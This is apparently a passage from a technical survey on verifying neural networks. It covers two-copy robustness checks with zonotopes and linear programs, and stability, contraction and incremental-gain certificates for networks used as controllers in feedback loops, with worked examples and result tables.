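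RaVeN (2024) also tracks differences through the layers. According to Fukuda and colleagues, it uses the same two lines and tightens them with information about each copy. For example, if a ReLU's input is negative in both copies, Δφ must be 0 whatever Δz is.

The convex region still contains points that the slope restriction excludes. With l = −0.15 and u = 0.15, it allows any Δφ from −0.075 to 0.075 when Δz = 0, although equal inputs always give equal outputs. SABRE, the verifier of Fukuda and colleagues, removes such points by splitting a problem into the cases Δz ≤ 0 and Δz ≥ 0. Each case leaves one triangle, so the linear program enforces the slope restriction exactly for that neuron. SABRE repeats this until it has proved every case, found a real counterexample or run out of time. It chooses the next neuron to split by estimating, from the dual of the linear program, which split will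 tighten the output bound most.

Earlier methods split on whether a ReLU in one copy is active. In a small example by Fukuda and colleagues, this split bounds the output difference between −0.15 and 0.15. Splitting instead on the sign of Δz, the difference between the two copies' inputs to the same ReLU, gives −0.067 to 0.15. They report that SABRE, which splits on Δz, solved more of 817 test problems than verifiers that split single neurons, and in less time. But the sign of Δz does not determine whether either ReLU is active, so SABRE may fail to prove a true property even after splitting every difference.

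Two-copy comparisons also work for networks other than ReLU networks. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) uses a Boolean satisfiability solver to check global robustness and fairness in networks of learned logic gates. The paper treats both as 2-safety properties that require similar inputs to give similar results.

### Encoding a pair of nearby inputs

In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) use linear programs only at the output layer. Their tool, TwoSafe, represents sets of values as zonotopes, which are sets of points c + Ge where the centre c and matrix G are fixed and each entry of the vector e ranges from −1 to 1. TwoSafe computes the effect of a linear layer on a zonotope exactly. It approximates a ReLU whose input can have either sign, and adds a new entry to e to account for the error.

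Computing a zonotope for each copy and subtracting one from the other doesn't cancel these errors. In one example, both copies receive the same input, so their outputs differ by 0, but subtraction only bounds the difference between −1 and 1. TwoSafe carries a third zonotope for the difference through the layers and gets exactly 0 in this example.

The starting zonotopes must contain all pairs of inputs at most ε apart, and preferably no others. Athavale and colleagues show that the obvious choices fail. The table uses a single input between 0 and 1 with ε = 0.1.

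| x | x′ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + 0.5e₁ | 0.5 + 0.5e₁ | x always equals x′, so the proof misses pairs such as 0 and 0.1 |
| 0.5 + 0.5e₁ | 0.5 + 0.5e₂ | x and x′ can differ by 1 |
| 0.5 + 0.5e₁ | 0.5 + 0.5e₁ + 0.1e₂ | x′ can be anywhere from −0.1 to 1.1 |
| 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂ | 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₃ | exactly the required pairs |

The first choice is unsound, and the next two are valid but loose. In the last one, the shared entry e₁ sets a point in the input range, and each copy's input can independently move up to 0.05 away from that point.

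Dividing the input range into smaller parts needs similar care. If a verifier checks [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1] separately for both copies, it misses the pair 0.49 and 0.51. TwoSafe divides the range of e₁ instead. The two halves then cover the inputs from 0 to 0.55 and from 0.45 to 1, so every nearby pair lies in at least one of them.

Athavale and colleagues also weaken the property. The 2024 definition requires the network to assign two nearby inputs the same class if it is confident about at least one of them. The new, symmetric definition requires this only if the network is confident about both. Suppose the confidence threshold is 80%, and a small change to the input changes the network's answer from "dog" with 95% confidence to "cat" with 60%. That pair violates the old definition but not the new one, since a user who rejects answers below 80% would discard the second answer.

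TwoSafe was tested on networks for particle classification, aircraft collision avoidance and recognizing human activities from sensor data, with a two-hour limit for each problem.

| Network | ReLUs | ε | Confidence threshold | 2024 definition | Symmetric definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | no result | proved in 58 s |
| Collision avoidance | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | no result | proved in 6,914 s |
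| Collision avoidance | 300 | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved in 182 s | proved in 146 s |
| Activities | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved in 1.4 s | proved in 11 s |
| Activities | 500 | 0.01 | 0.6 | no result | counterexample in 11 s |
| Activities | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | no result | proved in 11 s |

Their 2024 tool had been tested only on networks with up to 15 ReLUs. On the three networks in the table, it ran out of time or memory, or reported false counterexamples.

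A network's size does not determine how hard it is to verify. The activity network, the largest of the three, has 561 inputs, but several of its proofs took seconds. Its training penalized large weights, a technique that had already made other verification problems easier. The input region also matters. The proofs for the activity network cover its whole normalized input space, while those for collision avoidance cover a small box in which, for example, the first input stays between 0.6 and 0.68.

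## Neural networks inside feedback loops

Many controllers are trained networks that read the state of a plant and choose the next control input. With a linear plant, the loop is

x(k + 1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k),  u(k) = f(x(k)).

The activation functions are the only nonlinear part of the loop, so the loop is a Lur'e system with one nonlinearity φ for each neuron. Bounds on each neuron relative to its value at a known equilibrium can prove that the loop settles there. Slope restrictions can prove that all trajectories of the loop approach each other.

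### Convergence to a known equilibrium

Yin and colleagues choose an interval around the resting input of each first-layer neuron and use interval arithmetic to extend these intervals to the later layers. On its interval, neuron i satisfies an offset sector bound [αᵢ, βᵢ] about its resting point.

Let Δx = x − x* be the deviation from the equilibrium x*, and let Δu, Δvᵢ and Δwᵢ be the deviations of the control and of each neuron's input and output. A certificate consists of a positive definite matrix P and weights λᵢ ≥ 0 for which

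(AΔx + BΔu)ᵀP(AΔx + BΔu) − ΔxᵀPΔx + Σᵢ λᵢ(Δwᵢ − αᵢΔvᵢ)(βᵢΔvᵢ − Δwᵢ) < 0

unless Δx and all the Δwᵢ are zero. Δu and Δvᵢ depend linearly on Δx and the Δwᵢ, so this is a linear matrix inequality in P and the weights. The first two terms are the change of V(x) = ΔxᵀPΔx in one step. The sector bounds make the sum nonnegative, so V decreases.

The sector bounds are local, so the proof also has to keep the state where they hold. Let Wᵢ be the row of weights that leads to neuron i of the first layer, and let its interval extend a distance rᵢ to each side of the resting input. The second condition is

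WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ ≤ rᵢ² for every neuron i in the first layer.

The left side is the largest value that (WᵢΔx)² takes on the ellipsoid V(x) ≤ 1, so every neuron stays in its interval while the state is in the ellipsoid. Since V decreases, the state stays in the ellipsoid and tends to x*. The ellipsoid is therefore part of the region of attraction, the set of initial states from which the loop tends to x*. Narrow intervals give tighter sector bounds but leave less room for the ellipsoid, so Yin and colleagues suggest trying several widths.

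In the unstable loop x(k + 1) = 1.2x(k) − 0.8 tanh(x(k)), the sector bound on [−r, r] is [tanh(r)/r, 1], and V decreases if tanh(r)/r > 1/4, which holds for every r below 3.997. The loop has two other resting points at ±3.997, so these certificates cover the whole region of attraction.

Two trajectories in this region can move apart even though both tend to 0. In one step, the states 3.9 and 3.8 become 3.88 and 3.76, so the distance between them grows from 0.10 to 0.12. With a fixed P, an incremental proof for this loop works only where the slope of tanh exceeds 1/4, that is, for states within ±1.317.

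Yin and colleagues also analyse a car that follows a lane at 28 m/s. The state contains the car's distance from the lane edge, its heading angle and their rates of change. A network with two layers of 32 tanh neurons sets the steering angle, and the proof allows for unknown linear steering dynamics with a gain of up to 0.1. Local sector bounds alone certify an ellipsoid with det(P⁻¹) = 3.2 × 10⁵. Adding constraints that compare each neuron with itself one step earlier raises this to 1.1 × 10⁶. The paper describes the determinant as proportional to the ellipsoid's volume, but the volume is proportional to the determinant's square root, so the certified region grows by a factor of about 1.85, not 3.4. The added constraints are dynamic multipliers, which fail the subtraction test, so they cannot help prove that trajectories approach each other.

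### When the equilibrium moves or disappears

Yin and colleagues set up both of their examples, an inverted pendulum and a car, so that the equilibrium is at zero. For the pendulum, they set the network's biases to zero during training. For the car, they analyse only a straight road, although the training included curves with radii down to 200 metres. A curve of constant radius moves the equilibrium, so the analysis needs new offset sectors and a new ellipsoid for each curvature.

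Adding a constant input d = 0.375 to the tanh loop moves its stable resting point from 0 to 0.82, and an unstable resting point at 1.97 now limits the region of attraction. A trajectory from x = 3 tends to 0 when d = 0 but grows without bound when d = 0.375. If d exceeds 0.429, the loop has no stable resting point.

If part of the plant is uncertain, the equilibrium may be unknown. Suppose a bias in the network produces a constant control, and the actuator's gain may be off by 5%. The equilibrium then depends on the actual gain, so there is no single x* around which to define the offset sectors. Yin and colleagues avoid this problem in their robust theorem by assuming that the equilibrium is at zero and that the uncertain component returns zero when its input is zero.

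Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, study pairs of trajectories because biases, and any disturbance or set point that both trajectories share, cancel when one trajectory is subtracted from the other. A global incremental certificate therefore does not require knowing the equilibrium and remains valid when the equilibrium moves.

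### Contraction

A system x(k + 1) = F(x(k)) is contracting if there are a positive definite matrix P and a number ρ < 1 with

‖F(x) − F(y)‖_P ≤ ρ‖x − y‖_P for all x and y, where ‖x‖_P = (xᵀPx)^½.

Each step then shrinks the distance between any two trajectories to at most ρ times its previous value, which means that F has a Lipschitz constant below 1 in a suitable norm.

If F doesn't change with time, contraction also implies that an equilibrium exists. Shifting a trajectory x(0), x(1), x(2), … by one step gives another trajectory, x(1), x(2), x(3), …, so the distance from x(k) to x(k + 1) shrinks by at least the factor ρ at every step. These distances have a finite sum, so the trajectory converges. Its limit is an equilibrium, and every other trajectory converges to it too.

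A general form for recurrent networks, and for a linear plant with a network controller, is

x(k + 1) = Ax(k) + Bw(k) + b₁,  w(k) = φ(v(k)),  v(k) = Cx(k) + Dw(k) + b₂.

The matrix D describes how neurons feed each other within a time step. For a controller with several layers, it contains the weights between consecutive layers. If D also contains loops, the network has to solve an equation for w at every time step. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021) introduced models of this kind in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*. The "equilibrium" in the name is the solution w, not a resting state of the system.

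Subtracting two trajectories removes b₁ and b₂. If φ has the slope restriction [0, 1], the S-procedure gives the condition

‖AΔx + BΔw‖²_P − ρ²‖Δx‖²_P + 2 Σᵢ λᵢΔwᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) < 0

unless Δx and Δw are both zero, where Δv = CΔx + DΔw and every λᵢ ≥ 0. This has almost the same form as the inequality of Yin and colleagues. But Δ now denotes the difference between any two trajectories, so the slope restriction has to replace the offset sectors.

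The same inequality implies that the equation for w has at most one solution. If w and w′ both solve it for the same x, then Δx = 0 and the slope restriction makes the sum nonnegative. The left side is then nonnegative too, so Δw = 0.

### What "sharp" means in the conditions of April 2026

Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting Neural Networks*, derive conditions for two simpler architectures in discrete and continuous time. One of them is the firing-rate network

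dx/dt = −x + φ(Wx + Bu),

where u is an input. It is contracting with rate c if any two trajectories with the same input approach each other at least as fast as e^(−ct). For slopes in [0, 1], the condition is that a positive definite P and a diagonal Q with positive entries make the matrix with block rows

(−2(1 − c)P, P + WᵀQ) and (P + QW, −2Q)

negative semidefinite.

If W is symmetric, this condition gives the best possible decay rate. Let α be the largest eigenvalue of W. For 0 < α < 1, the matrix inequality proves a decay rate of 1 − α. No larger rate can hold for every φ with slopes in [0, 1], because φ(z) = z turns the network into a linear system whose slowest mode decays at rate 1 − α. If every eigenvalue of W is negative, the inequality proves a rate of 1, which is the exact rate when φ is constant.

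For other weight matrices, the theorem proves only that a network is contracting if the inequality has a solution, so "sharp" doesn't mean necessary and sufficient there. An extended version, *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026), notes that the underlying criterion uses only the trivial direction of the S-procedure. A network may therefore be contracting even if the inequality has no solution.

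The condition uses the fact that common activation functions never decrease. Earlier work often assumed only that slopes lie in [−1, 1]. For the single neuron dx/dt = −x + φ(wx), that assumption requires |w| < 1. Assuming slopes in [0, 1] allows every w < 1, including strong inhibitory weights such as w = −5. In discrete time, x(k + 1) = φ(wx(k)) still requires |w| < 1, because with φ(z) = z and w = −5 the state grows fivefold in magnitude at every step.

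The search for a full matrix P is also essential. A simpler test checks only whether some diagonal Q makes QW + WᵀQ − 2Q negative definite. The matrix W with rows (0, 4) and (−4, 0) passes this test with Q = I, but the network isn't contracting for any P. When the first neuron has slope 1 and the second has slope 0, contraction requires p₂₂ > 4p₁₁, where p₁₁ and p₂₂ are the diagonal entries of P. With the slopes exchanged, it requires p₁₁ > 4p₂₂. These conditions can't both hold because p₁₁ and p₂₂ are positive.

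### Changing set points and unmeasured states

Gokhale and colleagues use contraction to make a plant follow a set point r. They model the plant as a firing-rate network with output y and adjust its input slowly:

du/dt = εK(r − y).

For each constant input u, the contracting network has exactly one equilibrium x*(u). If ε is small enough, the state stays close to this equilibrium as u changes, and u keeps changing until the output y equals the reference r. Solving a further matrix inequality gives the gain K. In a simulation, the controller tracked its reference on a model of two connected water tanks with eight tanh neurons.

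The theorem for K assumes slopes in [δ, 1]. Its matrix inequality has no solution when δ = 0, so δ must be positive. But the slope of tanh tends to 0 for large inputs, so no positive δ bounds it from below on the whole real line. The theorem therefore applies to the tank example only with a regional condition that keeps the neurons' inputs in a bounded interval.

The extended version also covers plants whose state an observer has to estimate. The plant's true trajectory is also a possible trajectory of the observer, so if the observer is contracting, its estimate approaches the true state exponentially. If the controller would also make the plant contracting when given the true state, the complete loop converges to its equilibrium from every initial state, though it need not be contracting.

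### Incremental gain with a deep network

Wang and colleagues consider a linear plant connected to a deep network and an uncertain component, such as an actuator whose gain is not known exactly. A disturbance d enters the loop, and e is an output that should react little to it. They look for a bound √γ on the incremental gain from d to e, which they call the incremental ℓ₂ gain. Their definition allows the two trajectories to start from different states:

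Σ ‖Δe(k)‖² ≤ γ Σ ‖Δd(k)‖² + χ(x₀, x₀′),

with both sums from k = 0 to K, for every K. The term χ is zero when the two initial states are equal.

Layer l of the network computes hₗ = φ(Wₗhₗ₋₁ + bₗ), where φ has slopes in [0, 1]. For two trajectories,

2 Σₗ ΔhₗᵀΛₗ(WₗΔhₗ₋₁ − Δhₗ) ≥ 0,

where each Λₗ is a diagonal matrix with nonnegative entries. These are the same multipliers as in the valid versions of LipSDP. Call the left side N, for network. Let U be the corresponding quadratic expression for the uncertain component, whose sum up to any time is nonnegative. The full linear matrix inequality requires

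V(k + 1) − V(k) + ‖Δe‖² − γ‖Δd‖² + N + U < 0

whenever the differences are not all zero. Here V is a quadratic function of the difference between the two states, as in the proof of contraction. Summing over time removes N and U, since their sums are nonnegative, and leaves the gain inequality with χ = V(0). If both trajectories also have the same disturbance, they approach each other.

The matrix has a row for every neuron. In one example, the network has 100 layers of 50 neurons, so the matrix has 5,000 rows for the neurons and four for the rest of the loop. A problem with a matrix this size is too large for an ordinary computer.

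A small-gain test is much smaller because it replaces the whole network with its Lipschitz bound. But a Lipschitz bound doesn't record the direction in which the output moves. For example, consider

x(k + 1) = 0.9x(k) − 0.8φ(x(k)).

If the slopes of φ lie in [0, 1], each step multiplies the distance between two trajectories by a factor between 0.1 and 0.9. A Lipschitz bound of 1 also allows φ to decrease, in which case the factor could reach 1.7. The small-gain test uses only the Lipschitz bound, so it fails even though the loop is contracting.

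### A condition whose size does not depend on depth

Wang and colleagues split the full inequality into two parts. Let ξ contain the signals that can affect the network's input, and let w be its output. They look for a quadratic form s(Δξ, Δw) with two properties:

- The constraints on the neurons prove that s ≤ 0 for every pair of inputs to the network.
- The terms of the full inequality other than N add up to less than s.

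Together these imply that V decreases when Δd = 0, once one sums over time to account for U. The small-gain test is the special case

s = ‖Δw‖²/L − ‖Δξ‖²,

where √L is a Lipschitz bound for the network. A general s can also contain products of Δξ and Δw. For the single neuron above, s = −2λΔw(Δx − Δw) records that the output never moves against the input, and this is the information that the small-gain test lacks.

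Every solution of the full inequality can be split this way, so the split itself excludes no solutions. Fixing most of the multipliers in advance reduces the computation. A fast Lipschitz algorithm, such as ECLipsE, chooses Λₗ for every layer except the last. A recursion through these layers then condenses them into matrices whose size depends only on the plant and the next-to-last layer. The remaining matrix inequality covers the plant and the last two layers. In the same example, with 50 neurons per layer, its largest matrix has 104 rows whether the network has 100 layers or 5,000. The Lipschitz algorithm must still go through every layer, so the total computing time can grow with depth.

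The multipliers may be poor for this loop, so the method alternates between updating different parts of s and choosing new multipliers, for at most ten rounds. If it finds no certificate, it returns "unknown", because the full inequality may still have a solution.

Wang and colleagues compare the bounds on two artificial plants with one and five state variables, and on a spacecraft that docks with another. The table gives the bounds on the incremental gain.

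| Plant | Layers | Full inequality | Reduced condition | Small-gain test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 20 | 6.48 | 6.51 | 7.40 |
| One state | 60 | 6.41 | 6.46 | 7.14 |
| One state | 100 | out of memory | 6.49 | 7.35 |
| One state | 5,000 | out of memory | 6.92 | 7.61 |
| Five states | 20 | 7.76 | 7.91 | 9.82 |
| Five states | 60 | 7.68 | 7.75 | 9.20 |
| Five states | 100 | out of memory | 7.98 | 9.72 |
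| Five states | 5,000 | out of memory | 7.72 | 10.29 |
| Spacecraft | 3 | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.79 |

The reduced condition comes within 3% of the full inequality on the artificial plants and within 7% on the spacecraft, where the small-gain bound is 56% too high. There is no full solution to compare with at 5,000 layers. EP-LipSDP, the most accurate Lipschitz algorithm, also ran out of memory at that depth, so the two 5,000-layer rows use a faster variant of ECLipsE.

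The choice of Lipschitz algorithm can affect the bound more than the choice between the reduced condition and the small-gain test. For the one-state plant with a 100-layer network, the reduced condition gave a bound of 10.32 with another fast variant, ECLipsE-SN, while the small-gain test gave a smaller bound of 7.35 with EP-LipSDP. When both methods used the same Lipschitz algorithm, the reduced condition gave the smaller bound in every case where both returned a result. Their computing times were similar, but the reported times cover only one run at the final value of γ, not the search for it.

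The spacecraft example is closer to practice than the other two. Its network has 514 tanh neurons with biases and adds a correction to a standard linear controller. The proof holds even if the gain of each of two thrust channels is off by up to 5%. The network is small enough to use the full inequality, so the example tests the accuracy of the reduced condition but doesn't show that it is needed.

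### Approaching each other without settling

The incremental certificate doesn't always guarantee that the loop comes to rest. In the counterexample of Wang and colleagues, the network has zero weight and returns its bias b, and the uncertain component multiplies the state by a gain that switches at every step:

x(k + 1) = (0.5 + β(k))x(k) + b, with β(k) = 0.2 for even k and 0.1 for odd k.

The distance between two trajectories is multiplied by 0.7 or 0.6 at each step, and the full matrix inequality has a solution. But with b = 1, every trajectory ends up alternating between about 2.76 and 2.93. A limit x* would have to satisfy both x* = 0.7x* + b and x* = 0.6x* + b, which is impossible unless b = 0.

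The earlier proof that an equilibrium exists fails here because the system changes with time. Shifting a trajectory by one step puts the gains in the opposite order, so the result is no longer a trajectory of the same system. Shifting it by two steps restores the order, so the argument instead proves convergence to a response that repeats every two steps, and the system does behave this way.

Trajectories again converge to a point if at least one trajectory without external input converges to some x*, because every other trajectory approaches that one. Yin and colleagues satisfy this assumption by placing the equilibrium at the origin. The assumption also holds if the loop contains no uncertain component, because the system then doesn't change with time and the contraction argument applies.

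Wang and colleagues also prove that each trajectory stays bounded when there is no external input, under a slightly stronger condition on the uncertain component. They compare the trajectory with zero and treat the biases as a bounded disturbance. This requires φ(0) = 0, which the proofs of convergence between trajectories and of incremental gain don't need because they use only differences between trajectories.

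### Conditions on the other components

A slope-restricted network is not enough for an incremental proof if the loop contains other nonlinear components. Suppose an uncertain component turns a signal p into q. Wang and colleagues pass the differences Δp and Δq through a linear filter with output Δr and require

Σ ρ⁻ᵏ Δr(k)ᵀMΔr(k) ≥ 0

for every pair of input signals, with the sum running from k = 0 to any time K. The matrix M and a number ρ between 0 and 1 are part of the description of the component. The value ρ = 1 is enough for the gain bound and for convergence between trajectories, but the proof that trajectories stay bounded requires ρ < 1. The component must also be causal, which means that its output doesn't depend on future inputs, and return zero for zero input. The complete loop must have exactly one trajectory for each initial state and external input.

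Linear components meet the incremental condition easily, because their gain and incremental gain are equal. If a thruster's gain is off by at most 5%, for example, the error satisfies |Δq| ≤ 0.05|Δp| as well as |q| ≤ 0.05|p|.

For nonlinear components, the incremental condition can be much looser than the condition on one input. In the pendulum example, Yin and colleagues treat θ − sin θ as an uncertain component, where θ is the angle from upright. For |θ| ≤ 0.73, its sector bound is [0, 0.087] and its slope restriction is [0, 0.2548]. Their stability proof can use the tighter sector bound. An incremental proof must use the slope restriction, which is almost three times as wide, and must keep θ within ±0.73 on both trajectories. It also cannot use the dynamic multipliers that Yin and colleagues apply to this component.

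If only a sector bound is known for the uncertain component, no incremental certificate for the network can prove that the loop's trajectories converge to each other under the same input. For example, the function g from the loop with gain 10 and two stable resting points could be the uncertain component of a loop whose network always returns zero. The network's Lipschitz constant would be 0, but two trajectories with the same constant input could still settle at 0.5 and 5.
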